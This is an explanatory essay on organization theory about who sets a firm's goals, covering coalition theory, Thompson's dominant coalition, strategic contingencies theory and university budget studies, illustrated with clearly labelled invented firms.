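# Who sets a firm's goals: dominant coalitions, powerful departments and top executives

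## What it means for a firm to have goals

A firm's goals are the ends its decisions serve, such as profit, growth, survival or a reputation for good workmanship. Scholars of economics, sociology and management disagree about where those goals come from. Preferences belong to people, and a firm is a legal arrangement among many people who want different things. A shareholder may want higher dividends, while a plant manager wants a new production line and the machinists want a shorter week. When a newspaper reports that a carmaker wants to enter the Indian market, some person or group in or around the company wanted this and got their way, perhaps over colleagues' objections. Asking who sets a firm's goals means asking who these people are and why they prevail.

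Textbook economics avoids the question of what it means for a firm to have goals by treating the firm as one person who maximizes profit. Blau, Perrow and colleagues, in *Organizations*, a group of encyclopedia articles from 1968, accept that this works for explaining how a market behaves but warn that it can mislead anyone who studies a single firm. Tolbert and Hiatt, in *On Organizations and Oligarchies*, find that recent research still tends to treat organizations as unitary actors, each with one coherent set of aims. They suspect this is partly for convenience. Most people who have worked in an organization would recognize that factions compete for control, but it is hard to derive predictions when the winning faction keeps changing.

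### The firm as a coalition

Richard Cyert and James March gave the best-known alternative in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They started from the claim that "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not", which Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, treats as a founding premise of the political view of organizations. In Cyert and March's theory, a firm is a coalition of managers, workers, owners, suppliers and customers. Each contributes something the business needs and asks for something in return, and the firm's goals are the terms on which they agree to keep cooperating.

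Coalition members bargain with what Cyert and March called side payments, meaning whatever one member gives another in exchange for support. A side payment can be money, a grant of authority, better personal treatment or a promise about policy. Promises about policy matter most here, because they settle what the organization will do as well as who benefits from it. Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favour strategy and organizations over finance and accounting. The promise also gives the school a direction it lacked before. Cash could not easily replace such promises, because decisions inside organizations are often impossible to write into an enforceable contract. Members therefore cannot first fix the total gains and then divide them up, and the promises that hold the coalition together also affect how large those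 gains will be.

The goals that result from this process may not fit together. Cyert and March thought that conflict inside firms mostly stays unresolved, and described two ways firms live with it. Managers can attend to goals in sequence, dealing with customers' complaints one quarter and costs the next, without reconciling the two. They can also draw on organizational slack, a surplus of resources that lets several groups pursue their own ends at once. When slack shrinks in bad years, someone has to choose among these goals.

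The coalition theory leaves open who chooses a firm's goals. It lists the participants and describes how they deal with one another, but it doesn't rank them by influence. A customer who buys one machine and a bank that holds most of the firm's debt both belong to the coalition in Cyert and March's sense, though nobody would expect their wishes to count equally.

### Official, operative and revealed goals

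To find out whose wishes counted, we need a way to tell what a firm's goals are, and the firm's own announcements are a poor guide. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1961 that anyone who wants to understand an organization should examine the goals reflected in its operating policies. He separated official goals, which an organization announces, from operative goals, which its actual decisions and spending serve. Kerr (1975), writing about reward systems that encourage the wrong behaviour, quotes a description of official goals as "purposely vague and general". His example is the statement that all Americans are entitled to health care. Almost nobody objects to that statement, but an operative version would have to specify where the money will come from and which other programmes will wait, and those details would lose it supporters.

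A firm's stated goal can differ widely from the goal its managers appear to pursue. Halden Instruments, an invented firm, makes meters for testing drinking water, and its annual report says its goal is to build the most accurate instruments in the world. Over four years, its research budget falls from $12 million to $9 million while its spending on sales rises from $10 million to $18 million. Its managers hire 140 salespeople and six engineers. They pay $60 million for two regional distributors but decline to buy a small sensor laboratory for $15 million. When orders drop in the third year, they cancel a sensor project within a month but open the new sales offices on schedule.

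Halden's revealed goal, the goal an observer would infer from what the firm does without having seen its annual report, is a larger share of the market. Each kind of evidence for this goal has its own weakness. The size of a budget reveals little by itself, since some activities cost more than others, and its change over several years is a better sign. Acquisitions involve large sums and are hard to undo, and sometimes, as with the sensor laboratory, the observer can also see what the managers turned down. Hiring indicates what work managers expect the firm to be doing some years ahead, though a wave of recruitment may only replace people who left. The order of cuts is probably the most telling evidence because, as Cyert and March argued, slack can pay for both research and sales offices in a good year, and only a shortage forces managers to rank them.

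Revealed goals can still differ from operative ones because observers make mistakes. They can mistake a means for an end, since every end can also be a means to something else. Perrow's article in the collection by Blau and colleagues discusses the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, an American charity that at first worked only on polio and later on a variety of diseases. This was a change of goal if the charity's goal was to fight polio, but only a change of means if the goal was to support medical research, keep the organization alive or keep its executives in prestigious positions. The observable facts fit all of these readings. Halden's managers might likewise be building up sales to pay for better sensors later.

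There may also have been no goal behind the spending. *Organizations as Action Generators* (Starbuck, 1983) argued that organizations act without reflection most of the time and that their members supply goals and problems afterwards to justify what was done. If Halden's accountants draw up each budget by adding a fixed percentage to the previous one, and some forgotten manager set a higher percentage for sales, then the sales budget rises because of routine. A lender's conditions could produce a similar pattern even if everyone at Halden opposed it. These objections weaken an inference from one budget line much more than one from Halden's whole record, in which budgets, purchases, hiring and cuts all fit the same goal and some choices meant giving up a visible alternative.

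### The people involved and the meaning of power

The shareholders of a publicly traded company own it and elect a board of directors. The board appoints the chief executive, can dismiss them, and approves the largest decisions. The chief executive works with a top management team, the senior executives who share in strategic decisions and usually report directly to the chief executive. The departments and divisions below them, such as sales, production, research and finance, are also called subunits. Lenders, suppliers, large customers, unions and regulators are not on the firm's payroll, but any of them may be able to make the firm meet a demand.

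Formally, authority in a firm starts with the owners and is delegated downward. In 1911 Robert Michels, a German sociologist who had been active in the Social Democratic party, gave a classic account of why authority tends not to stay with those who formally hold it. Members of a growing organization have to delegate decisions. The delegates learn things about how it works that ordinary members don't know, and over time they become hard to replace and free to pursue their own interests. Tolbert and Hiatt extend the argument from parties and unions to corporations, where executives have a duty to represent stockholders but may in practice govern for themselves. The evidence contradicts Michels's view that this outcome is inevitable. The International Typographical Union, a printers' union that researchers studied in the 1950s, kept two opposing factions and changed its officers regularly.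 Small pay differences between officials and members helped, as did the members' right to force a vote on an issue.

Executives in turn depend on the people under them. Chester Barnard wrote in his 1938 book on the work of executives that in good organizations superiors do not issue orders that subordinates cannot or will not obey. Subordinates also control information. A head of sales who wants more offices has a reason to submit an optimistic forecast. Cyert and March expected this kind of bias, and they expected whoever reads the forecast to discount it accordingly. Their impression was that most managers spend more time and energy managing their own coalition than dealing with the outside world. They did not measure this, but Gibbons finds that it makes sense of numerous case studies of managers' successes and failures.

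Power, then, is distinct from a place on the organization chart. *Power and the life cycles of organizations* (Mintzberg, 1984) defines it broadly, as the capacity to effect, or affect, organizational outcomes. A narrower definition, the ability to get an outcome that others would not have chosen, is more useful for asking whose preferences prevail. An observer would learn nothing about the power of the head of sales if everyone at Halden had favoured buying the distributors, but would learn a good deal if the head of research and two directors had opposed the purchase and lost. Under the narrower definition, however, power is hard to see when it is greatest, because colleagues who expect to lose may never object, and a researcher who counts open disputes will then find none.

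Perrow's 1963 history of a general hospital, which he summarizes in the collection by Blau and colleagues, connects power with operative goals. Control of the hospital passed from the trustees to the doctors and later to the administrators. Its official goals changed only gradually, but its operative goals changed sharply. The hospital went from serving poor Jewish patients to serving middle-class Jews and gentiles, research grew relative to teaching, and it started programmes that competed with non-Jewish hospitals, which it had previously avoided. Perrow had already proposed that an organization's technology and stage of growth determine which task is most pressing, whether that is raising capital, winning public acceptance, securing skills or coordinating the work. In his account, the group that can perform this task gains power, and its interests then limit which operative goals are possible.

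The case is suggestive, but it shows a problem with all research of this kind. Control of the hospital shifted in response to changes in technology and in what patients demanded, and those changes could have altered the hospital's policies no matter who was in charge. A single history cannot separate the effect of who held control from the direct effect of those changes.

### Rival answers

Four accounts try to fill the gap that Cyert and March left. In 1967, the organization theorist James Thompson held that an organization's goals are those of its dominant coalition, the group with enough combined power to decide its goals and main choices. According to the 1971 theory of strategic contingencies, power goes to whichever department handles the uncertainties that would otherwise keep other departments from doing their work. Henry Mintzberg distinguishes an external coalition of owners, unions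 and other outsiders from an internal coalition of the people who work in the organization, and explains control by how the two combine. Upper echelons theory, which Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason proposed in 1984, explains a firm's choices by the experience, values and personalities of its top executives.

Sceptics reject the assumption, shared by these accounts, that somebody inside or near the firm has a real choice to make. They argue that context leaves leaders little room. *Central Perspectives and Debates in Organization Theory* (Astley and Van de Ven, 1983) describes the strongest version of this view, which borrows from ecology. In this version, organizations are bad at changing their form, those that happen to fit an available niche survive, and the rest fail, so the manager's role is inactive or at most symbolic. A sceptic who holds this view would say that Halden has a large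 sales force because water-meter makers without one go out of business, and would see no need to ask what its executives wanted.

The accounts can all fit Halden's past and still imply different futures. Suppose its chief executive, a former salesman, retires and an engineer takes over while the market stays the same. If upper echelons theory is right, money should begin to move toward research, at least where the new chief executive has some latitude. Strategic contingencies theory implies that the sales department will keep its power for as long as finding customers remains the firm's hardest problem. The sceptic would expect little change in either strategy or results. Thompson's theory focuses on whether the engineer can assemble enough allies to govern, so the rest of the top team, and the distribution of power within it, matter as much as the chief executive.

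Now suppose that the chief executive stays and a regulator doubles the required accuracy of water meters. Sensors become the urgent problem, and strategic contingencies theory predicts that the engineers who can build them will gain power at the expense of sales. The engineers may gain less than the theory implies if sales executives use their control of budgets and promotions to keep their power. In Mintzberg's scheme, the regulator itself, or a large owner alarmed by the new rule, could also come to set the firm's direction.

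Another disagreement is about what would count as evidence. If Halden's research budget rose after the engineer arrived, that would not by itself show that her background caused the increase. The directors may have picked an engineer because they had already decided to spend more on sensors, in which case the goal was theirs.

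## Thompson's dominant coalition

James Thompson was a professor of business administration and sociology at Indiana University when he published *Organizations in Action* in 1967. Cyert and March had left open whose wishes count for most. Thompson answered that power comes from handling uncertainty. People who can deal with what an organization cannot predict become hard to do without, and this gives them a say in its goals. Thompson wrote his theory as numbered propositions. Miner, in *Sociological Open Systems Theory*, counts 59 main propositions and 34 subsidiary ones and describes them as conceptual, whereas James March and Herbert Simon had based the propositions in their 1958 book *Organizations* on the empirical research of the time. Thompson's claims about power are therefore hypotheses, though he worded them as general laws.

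### From uncertainty to power

Earlier writers had mostly studied organizations as either closed or open systems. Those who took the closed view saw an organization as built to reach a known goal, and left out anything its managers could not control. Those who took the open view saw it as dependent on its surroundings and trying above all to survive. Thompson combined the two views in a passage that Nickols (2019) reprints in *The Propositions of James D. Thompson*. He held that an organization faces uncertainty because it is open to its surroundings, but needs certainty because it is also subject to criteria of rationality.

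To act rationally, people need a desired outcome and a belief about what will cause it. A factory manager who wants 10,000 pumps by June can plan only if she can count on steel arriving, machines working and customers keeping their orders. Thompson named technology and the environment as the main sources of uncertainty. Methods may not produce the expected result, and suppliers, customers or governments may act unexpectedly.

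Managers first try to shield the technical core, the part of the organization that does its main work, such as an assembly line, from uncertainty. They stockpile steel, offer discounts in slow months and forecast demand, and if this fails they ration what they have. Some uncertainty always remains, and the organization depends on particular people to deal with it. For example, one buyer may be able to get steel during a shortage because the supplier trusts her.

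This dependence is the basis of power in Thompson's theory. He proposes that employees who deal with outsiders can get more in return for their work the more powerful the outsider is and the better they handle the organization's dependence on it. A buyer can therefore ask for a great deal if her supplier is a monopoly, but not if it is one of twenty. She also loses her advantage if the firm buys the supplier, even though she is as skilled as before.

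According to Thompson, people whose jobs give them wide discretion try to keep their power at least equal to their dependence on colleagues. Those with less power than that look for allies inside the organization and sometimes outside it. An executive who represents what Thompson called precarious values, roughly those with few committed defenders, can usually join an alliance only as a junior partner.

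### Who gets into the coalition

Thompson sorted decisions by whether people know what outcome they want and whether they know what would cause it. If they know both, the decision is computational. Anyone with the right formula can work out how much steel 10,000 pumps require, and a superior can check the answer. If they know what they want but are unsure what would cause it, the decision is judgmental and rests on experience. People who understand the causes but want different outcomes have to compromise, and when both the causes and the desired outcome are unclear, Thompson thought they needed inspiration.

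People who make decisions by judgment have more power than those who make them by computation, because others find it harder to check their work or replace them. This fits Thompson's Proposition 10.1, that the dominant coalition grows with the number of areas in which an organization has to rely on judgment. Thompson also predicted that the coalition is more likely to include someone who represents the core technology when that technology is less perfect, and that it will contain more specialists in dealing with outsiders when the environment is more varied. Under Proposition 10.2, an area gains representatives in the coalition when its decisions come to need judgment and loses them when those decisions become computational again.

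Orrin Laboratories, an invented firm, develops heart drugs. For fifteen years its regulator has taken ten to twelve months to review an application and has approved nearly every drug that passed two standard trials. Orrin's regulatory staff work from a checklist. The chief executive and the heads of research, finance and sales run the firm. They have eight compounds in development and want to launch two drugs a year.

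Then several patients die after taking a rival's drug, and the regulator becomes unpredictable. It asks some applicants for a third trial and others for five years of safety data, without publishing its criteria. Reviews take from eight to thirty months, and the regulator rejects two of Orrin's next three applications. Orrin's executives still want approval but no longer know what evidence will get it, so preparing an application, which used to be a computational task, now requires judgment.

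The head of regulatory affairs used to work for the agency, and she guesses its demands better than anyone else at Orrin. Her colleagues start asking her advice before they design trials, forecast revenue or hire salespeople. Within a year she joins the committee that decides which drugs to develop. The head of research keeps his seat because promising compounds still fail for reasons chemists cannot foresee. The head of manufacturing, whose machines reliably turn out identical tablets, still has no seat. When Orrin starts selling in three countries where public insurers negotiate prices, a pricing specialist also joins the committee.

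Orrin's operative goal also changes, from launching as many drugs as possible to making sure that each drug wins approval. The head of regulatory affairs argues that one rejection costs more than a year's delay, and the committee drops four of the eight compounds to pay for longer safety trials of the others.

### Conflict and the inner circle

A larger coalition is usually harder to hold together. Thompson expected the potential for conflict to rise as members depended more on one another, as outside forces pressed them to compromise over what they wanted, and as the number of professions among them grew. At Orrin, the research and regulatory departments need the same trial patients and money. The regulator has forced the committee to choose between new compounds and safety evidence, which it could previously avoid doing. Chemists and salespeople now also have to agree with a lawyer and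 an economist, who worry about different risks.

In Thompson's theory, an uncertain and varied environment brings more people into the coalition, and they may find it harder to agree just when the firm needs decisions. His solution to this problem was the inner circle, a smaller group that emerges to conduct the coalition's business when power is widely distributed. He held that an organization with dispersed power cannot act without an effective inner circle, because the full coalition can ratify a compromise but cannot work one out.

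A likely reason is that each member of a large committee can withhold something the others need, and that a concession made in front of everyone invites further demands. At Orrin, the chief executive and the heads of finance and regulatory affairs meet on Mondays, before the committee's Thursday meeting. They let the head of research keep one risky compound, and in return he accepts the regulatory head's veto over trial designs. They also promise the director of a small, loss-making rare-disease programme with few defenders two more years of funding in exchange for her support. She is a junior partner in Thompson's sense. The committee then approves the whole package in twenty minutes.

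Thompson held that the central figure in an organization of this kind is "the individual who can manage the coalition". At Orrin this could be the head of finance, who knows little about the regulator but has a good sense of what each colleague will accept. Expertise about an urgent problem can get someone into the coalition without putting them at its centre. Counting the coalition's members may therefore overstate how many people shape the firm's goals.

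The propositions about the inner circle are hard to refute. A defender of the theory can credit the inner circle when a firm with dispersed power acts decisively, and call it ineffective when the firm is paralysed. To test the claim, a researcher would need a sign of effectiveness other than decisive action, such as how often the full committee rewrites the inner circle's proposals.

### How goals change

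Thompson expected changes in what an organization depends on to threaten some coalitions and make new ones possible. In Proposition 9.11, he adds that an organization's internal politics move faster and its goals change more often when its technology and environment are more dynamic. If Orrin's regulator publishes clear criteria after four years, the regulatory staff can go back to their checklist, and Proposition 10.2 implies that their head will lose her place. A rival might then sell a cheap copy of Orrin's main drug, which would make pricing the hardest problem and strengthen the pricing specialist. A brickmaker with a reliable kiln and steady customers might keep the same coalition and goals for decades.

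*Organizational Adaptation Under Goal Multiplicity* counts dominant coalition theory among the most influential parts of the behavioral theory of the firm, along with the theory of problemistic search, in which managers look for new solutions when results fall short of a target. It argues for linking the two, starting from the view that growing dynamism and uncertainty are changing organizations' goals and the prominence of each goal. Thompson's account needs such a link because managers have to notice a change in the environment before they can respond to it.

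Proposition 9.12 gives a reason to expect goals to change more slowly. Organizations sometimes solve a present problem by giving away future control over resources, which limits their ability to adapt later. Suppose the head of regulatory affairs had threatened to resign during the crisis, and Orrin had kept her by making her veto permanent and guaranteeing her a fixed share of the research budget. She would still have both after the regulator became predictable again. Frequent shocks might therefore leave a firm with old bargains that make its goals harder to change. We cannot tell from Thompson's propositions which of the two effects is stronger.

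### What the formal reconstruction derives

Thompson argued informally for his propositions, and critics doubted whether they followed from a common set of assumptions. In *Reducing Uncertainty*, Kamps and Pólos (1999) examined this question for the book's second chapter, on protecting the technical core. They translated the chapter's argument into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their relations, and checked the proofs with a computer program.

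Kamps and Pólos's theory has ten basic concepts and eight assumptions. The main argument starts with an influence from the environment, such as irregular deliveries of steel, that reaches the technical core. Kamps and Pólos assume that such influences cause uncertainty, that an organization evaluates its core by standards of rationality, and that it tries to reduce uncertainty for any part it evaluates this way. The organization must therefore try to reduce the uncertainty in its core. They also assume that it has some control over the influences on its parts, and that when it wants to reduce something, it will also try to reduce any cause it controls. The organization will therefore try to make deliveries less irregular for the core.

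They used arguments of this kind to derive four of the chapter's five propositions: organizations try to seal off their core, buffer it with stocks, smooth out fluctuations in supply and demand, and anticipate changes they cannot otherwise absorb. They did not derive the fifth, that organizations resort to rationing when the other methods fail. They argued that explaining rationing requires material from later chapters on how an organization's parts depend on one another.

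The reconstruction also implied that organizations should try to loosen the constraints outsiders place on them, which Thompson had not stated. Kamps and Pólos called this negotiating. They found support in research showing that American employers had collectively influenced what counted as compliance with equal employment laws. Orrin and its rivals might likewise press the regulator to publish its criteria. Orrin's head of regulatory affairs would be the best person to lead that campaign, but would have a reason to want it to fail, because published criteria would make the head easier to replace.

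Kamps and Pólos found that Thompson's propositions do not hold for what they called atomic organizations, which have no separate unit for their main work. Many family firms and start-ups are like this, because the owner both manages the business and makes the product. No layer of management protects the work from outside events, so any shock to the firm reaches its core at full strength. Kamps and Pólos suggested this may help explain why so many small and new firms fail. Their result depends partly on their decision to treat the whole of such a firm as its core, since Thompson did not discuss what the core would be in this case.

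Kamps and Pólos did not formalize Thompson's chapters on power, so their work does not confirm his theory of the dominant coalition. Their logic also treats the organization as a single actor that tries to reduce uncertainty. It therefore cannot establish whose preferences win when individuals bargain over what the organization will do, which is the subject of Thompson's later chapters.

Textbook writers have neglected the same chapters. *J.D. Thompson's Organizations in Action 50th Anniversary* (Barbini and Masino, 2017) includes a survey of 102 textbooks and theoretical works, 60 of which discuss Thompson. Those 60 concentrate on the first part of his book, especially uncertainty, technology and coordination, while the propositions about coalitions are in the second part.

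### The charge of circularity

Critics can object that Thompson's explanation is circular. He explained an organization's goals by its dominant coalition, but a researcher may be able to identify that coalition only by seeing whose goals the organization pursues. If Orrin pays for longer safety trials, the researcher concludes that the people who wanted them are dominant, and then explains the spending by their dominance, so no budget could contradict the account. It is also true by definition that a dominant coalition sets the firm's goals, because the term means a group with enough power to set them.

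The objection holds for research that works backward from outcomes, but not for Thompson's propositions about membership. Thompson uses the state of the technology and the environment to predict who will belong to the coalition. A researcher can find out whether Orrin's applications require judgment without knowing what any of its executives want, and can then test whether the people who exercise that judgment gain power.

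Measuring uncertainty can make the argument circular again, because powerful executives influence which problems their colleagues consider urgent. If a researcher asked Orrin's managers to name the firm's greatest uncertainty, they might name the regulator because the head of regulatory affairs had persuaded them. Her power would then have produced the evidence the researcher used to explain it.

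An adequate test would measure uncertainty, power and preferences separately, before the decisions it sought to explain. For Orrin, a researcher could use public records to calculate how much the regulator's review times vary. She could also find out which departments must wait for regulatory advice and how long Orrin would need to replace the person who gives it. Titles, pay and shareholdings are further evidence of executives' power. The researcher would also ask each executive privately how they would divide the next budget, before looking at the budget itself. The theory would be in doubt if review times became erratic but the head of regulatory affairs gained no influence, or if she gained influence but spending did not move toward what she had said she wanted.

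Even if the prediction about Orrin proved correct, it would be open to the same doubt as Perrow's hospital history, since an erratic regulator might push any committee toward longer safety trials. It would help to study several drug makers that face the same regulator but whose regulatory heads want different things, such as longer trials or seeking approval abroad first. If Thompson is right, each firm's spending should shift toward what its regulatory head wants once that person gains power. If every firm pays for longer trials instead, the regulator explains the change and the coalition adds little. Strategic contingencies theory later made the link between uncertainty and power easier to test by comparing departments within the same firm.

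## Why some departments have more power than others

The maintenance workers in a French tobacco monopoly stood no higher on the organization chart than the production workers, but they had much more power. The sociologist Michel Crozier described them in *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964), and *Theorising organisational power and politics* (Clark, 1978) sets out his explanation. Work at the monopoly was routine and predictable except that the machines kept breaking down, and only the maintenance workers could repair them. Production workers had to wait for the maintenance workers, who needed little from them in return. The maintenance workers also protected this advantage. Blueprints and written repair instructions had disappeared from the factories, so newcomers could learn the work only from existing maintenance workers.

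Fred Goldner found a similar pattern in a company's industrial relations unit, which negotiated with the unions and handled workers' grievances. Any manager could read the union agreement, but the unit's staff kept persuading colleagues that the clauses did not mean what they appeared to mean. Managers in operations therefore had to ask the unit what they were allowed to do. These managers had little power over the unit because it was a local branch of a central function in an otherwise decentralized company, and nobody could measure its productivity directly.

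Both cases fit Thompson's view that power comes from handling uncertainty. They concern horizontal power, the differences in power between groups at the same formal level.

### Strategic contingencies theory

David Hickson learned of Crozier's idea from a footnote in an American textbook announcing Crozier's forthcoming book on the subject. Hickson recalls in *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations* that he proposed to develop and test the idea when the University of Alberta invited him to set up a research team in 1968. In the resulting paper, *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*, Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971) looked for the sources of power in the division of labour rather than in individuals. Departments that divide up work depend on one another, and most of all on whichever department handles a strategic contingency, an uncertainty that would otherwise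 keep the rest from working.

The theory has three main variables. Coping with uncertainty is how well a department deals with events that would otherwise disrupt other departments. Substitutability is how easily the organization could get the same work done elsewhere. Centrality is the department's place in the flow of work, and it has two parts. Pervasiveness is how many other departments its work connects with, and immediacy is how quickly and severely the organization's main work would suffer if the department stopped.

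In *Horizontal Power Differences*, O'Byrne and Leavy (1997) explain that a department can cope with uncertainty by prevention, information or absorption. A purchasing department can prevent steel shortages by signing long-term contracts. It can also forecast them, so that production managers have time to plan, or absorb them by finding another supplier when a delivery fails. In each case the production managers can work as if the supply were certain.

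A department that faces uncertainty gains power only if it copes with that uncertainty. Two sales departments might have equally erratic customers. If the first finds a new order whenever a customer cancels, its factory can run at a steady pace, and the factory's managers come to rely on the sales staff. If the second passes every cancellation on to its factory, the managers there are no better off than if they dealt with the customers themselves. Crozier's maintenance workers would likewise have had little power if the machines had stayed broken.

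Hickson and colleagues expected a department's power to depend on some combination of coping, centrality and being hard to replace, but they did not specify how these variables combine or how much weight each carries. We therefore cannot use the theory to predict whether a department that copes very well but is easy to replace will outrank one that is average on everything. Hickson and colleagues also described departments as exchanging control of contingencies with one another. Astley and Zajac (1990) reject this view in *Beyond Dyadic Exchange*, arguing that power comes from the organization's whole workflow and not from the balance of dependence between pairs of departments. For example, a paint shop may be able to stop every car from leaving the factory, whatever the balance of dependence between it and the body shop.

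### The test in breweries and packaging factories

The team published its test in 1974, with Bob Hinings as first author. Hickson recalls that they chose small breweries and then packaging factories because each had the same easily understood departments, which made comparison simple. They studied the engineering, marketing, production and accounting departments of seven organizations, 28 departments in all. They measured power and its proposed causes by several methods, including interviews and questionnaires.

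Coping with uncertainty was most closely related to power, followed by immediacy, difficulty of replacement and pervasiveness. This order makes sense if colleagues care more about how soon they would suffer without a department than about how many of them deal with it. But 28 departments are a small sample for such a detailed ranking, especially as departments in the same firm are not independent cases. Much of the evidence also came from managers' judgments, which brings back the risk of circularity in Thompson's theory.

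Charles Perrow reached a compatible result in a study of twelve industrial firms. He asked people in each firm to rank the power of sales, production, research and development, and staff services, and sales generally came first. Perrow argued that this was because sales absorbed most of the uncertainty about customers, which he considered the main problem for firms in a market economy. Clark objects that Perrow collected perceptions of power and treated them as facts.

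### Outside money and university budgets

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik proposed a related theory in which a department gains power by providing resources the organization needs. They tested it at the University of Illinois, where 29 departments competed for the same budget and the records covered 13 years. *Some Theoretical Implications of Power, Resource Allocation, and Theories of Action* (Bell, 1985) reproduces the tables from their two 1974 articles on the theory.

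Pfeffer and Salancik measured power in two ways. They asked each department head to rate every department's power on an eight-point scale, defining power as the ability to bring decisions closer to what the department wanted. They also counted each department's seats on university committees, including the budget committee and the research board, which distributed research grants. The heads' ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with seats on the research board and 0.61 with seats on all the committees, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This agreement suggests that a department's reputation for power had some basis in fact.

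Outside money was the best predictor of this reputation. The heads' ratings correlated 0.72 with a department's restricted funds, which came from outside grants and contracts, and 0.76 with the share of its faculty supported by those funds. They correlated 0.66 with national rank and only 0.14 with undergraduate teaching. One likely reason is that part of each grant, called overhead, paid for the university's general costs, so departments with large grants benefited others as well as themselves. Teaching undergraduates was also essential to the university, but nearly every department could do it.

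Testing whether power affected budgets was harder, because a department with more students would receive more money under almost any reasonable rule. Pfeffer and Salancik therefore used regression, which estimates how one factor relates to an outcome while holding others constant. They looked at general funds, over which administrators had the most discretion. With teaching workload held constant, a department's seats on the research board and on the committees as a whole still predicted its share of these funds. Workload also mattered in every version of the analysis. They also found that the more powerful a department was, the less closely its resources followed its workload over time.

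Committee seats are an awkward measure of power, though, because a seat can give a department power as well as indicate power it already has, as Pfeffer and Salancik recognized. A large and well-funded department might also hold more seats because it has more senior professors with time for committee work. Departments with more power tended to get more money even after accounting for workload, but the results do not show how much of that money they got because of their power.

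### Scarcity and disputed criteria

Power is more likely to affect a decision when people want different things and cannot all have them. Pfeffer argued in 1977 that departments use power to compete for a resource that is scarce and important to most of them, and that power matters more when decision makers have discretion, face uncertainty and meet in private. When a firm has slack resources, departments have little need to use power, since a department head can get a new post without defeating anyone.

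Agreed criteria limit power in a similar way. A committee that has agreed to divide money by student numbers only has to count students. But if some members think graduate students should count for more and others want to reward national reputation, each rule produces a different budget, and the members have to choose between them by persuasion, bargaining or votes.

At Illinois, Salancik and Pfeffer asked the department heads to rank seven resources by scarcity and importance. University graduate fellowships ranked first on both, followed by research board grants. The heads' ratings of a department's power correlated at 0.58 and 0.56 with its share of these two resources, but at only 0.15 with its share of summer faculty fellowships, which were less scarce and less important. When Salancik and Pfeffer controlled for objective criteria, the first two correlations fell to 0.25 and 0.32. Seats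 on the research board remained a strong predictor, at 0.83 for graduate fellowships and 0.72 for research grants. But the board itself allocated money of this kind, so these larger figures may mean only that departments with seats on the board got more of the money it gave out.

*University Budgets and Organizational Decision Making* (Hills and Mahoney, 1978) is the best-known comparison of good and lean years. It covers 30 budget units at the University of Minnesota from 1964 to 1975, and counts 1971 to 1974 as lean. Because formulas set much of the budget, Hills and Mahoney examined only the discretionary increases. In the good years, these increases followed a unit's previous budget and its workload. In the lean years, workload no longer had a detectable effect, and the strongest predictor was whether the unit had an advisory board of outsiders. The standardized coefficient for having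 a board, which measures its effect relative to the other factors, rose from 0.14 in the good years to 0.41 in the lean ones.

This supports the claim about scarcity on only one measure of power. Departments with more committee seats tended to get slightly smaller increases in the good years, and seats had no clear relationship with increases in the lean years, perhaps because none of the committees at Minnesota allocated money. Having an advisory board may also reflect something other than power. Professional schools seem more likely than philosophy departments to have one, and administrators may have favoured professional training for other reasons when money was short.

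Pfeffer and William Moore repeated the Illinois research on two campuses of the University of California in 1980. Enrolment and grants both predicted a department's seats on committees, and those seats predicted its share of the budget after controlling for enrolment. Power had stronger effects on the campus where resources were scarcer, but with only two campuses, any other difference between them could explain this.

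In a 1981 study of Stanford University, Ellen Chaffee followed 38 departments over ten years and found that both power and teaching affected budgets, but that the effect was smaller than at Illinois. Stanford's provost allocated funds using explicit criteria. Bell argues that the provost and his staff had needed power to establish those criteria, and that they exercised it mainly by persuading others to accept their values. If Bell is right, explicit criteria can reduce departments' influence on each year's budget while preserving the preferences of whoever set them.

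### Where the two theories disagree

A department that brings in scarce money usually also reduces uncertainty for other departments, so the two theories often predict that the same department will be the most powerful. Their predictions differ when one department handles the uncertainty and another brings in the money. Wyre Testing, an invented firm, tests building materials for manufacturers. Its contracts department wins the work, its equipment department repairs old machines that fail without warning, and its records department files the results. The scores below run from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

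| Department | Coping with uncertainty | Pervasiveness | Immediacy | Difficulty of replacement | Share of outside income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 100% |
| Equipment | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0% |
| Records | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

Both theories imply that the records department will be weak and the contracts department powerful. Records is pervasive, because every department sends it results, but it could close for a week without delaying a test, and an agency could supply replacement staff. The theories disagree about the equipment department. Strategic contingencies theory implies that it will be the most powerful department, but if power comes from outside income, as the Illinois results suggest, it should have hardly any power.

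We would learn more from seeing which department wins when the departments want something the firm does not need, such as the only offices with a river view. Watching whether Wyre buys spare parts could not settle the question, because any sensible manager would buy them.

Either side could also defend its theory by broadening its terms. Salancik and Pfeffer might say that skill in repairing old machines is itself a scarce resource. Hickson and colleagues might say that a department with a steady income prevents uncertainty about money. If both broader definitions are allowed, the theories make nearly the same predictions, and Wyre cannot be used to test one against the other. A researcher would have to decide what counts as a resource, and what counts as coping, before finding out who has power.

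### How departments use and keep power

Salancik and Pfeffer argue in *Who Gets Power--and How They Hold onto It* that politics can be good for a firm, because political power is one of the few means of bringing an organization into line with its circumstances. If the people who can solve its most pressing problem gain power, the organization will tend to work on that problem. But they also argue that power built into rules, formal authority and information systems tends to shield an organization from the demands of its environment. Those who hold power want to keep it, and they can use it to secure money, put allies in important posts and define what the organization's problems are. A group can therefore become entrenched, keeping its power after the original reason for it has weakened.

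Controlling information is effective because it rarely looks like a use of power. A chapter of Pfeffer's later book *Managing with power* covers the politics of information and analysis. At Wyre, the equipment department keeps the only log of breakdowns. Its head, who would lose power if Wyre bought reliable machines, could report how many failures the staff repaired last year and leave out how many a new machine would have avoided. The directors might then draw the wrong conclusion from accurate figures.

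Appointments make a department's advantage last longer. If the head of equipment can get a former repair engineer promoted to operations director, the department gains a senior ally who sees breakdowns as the firm's main problem. It may keep this ally long after the machines have improved. Committee seats at Illinois could have worked the same way, since they gave departments a say in later allocations.

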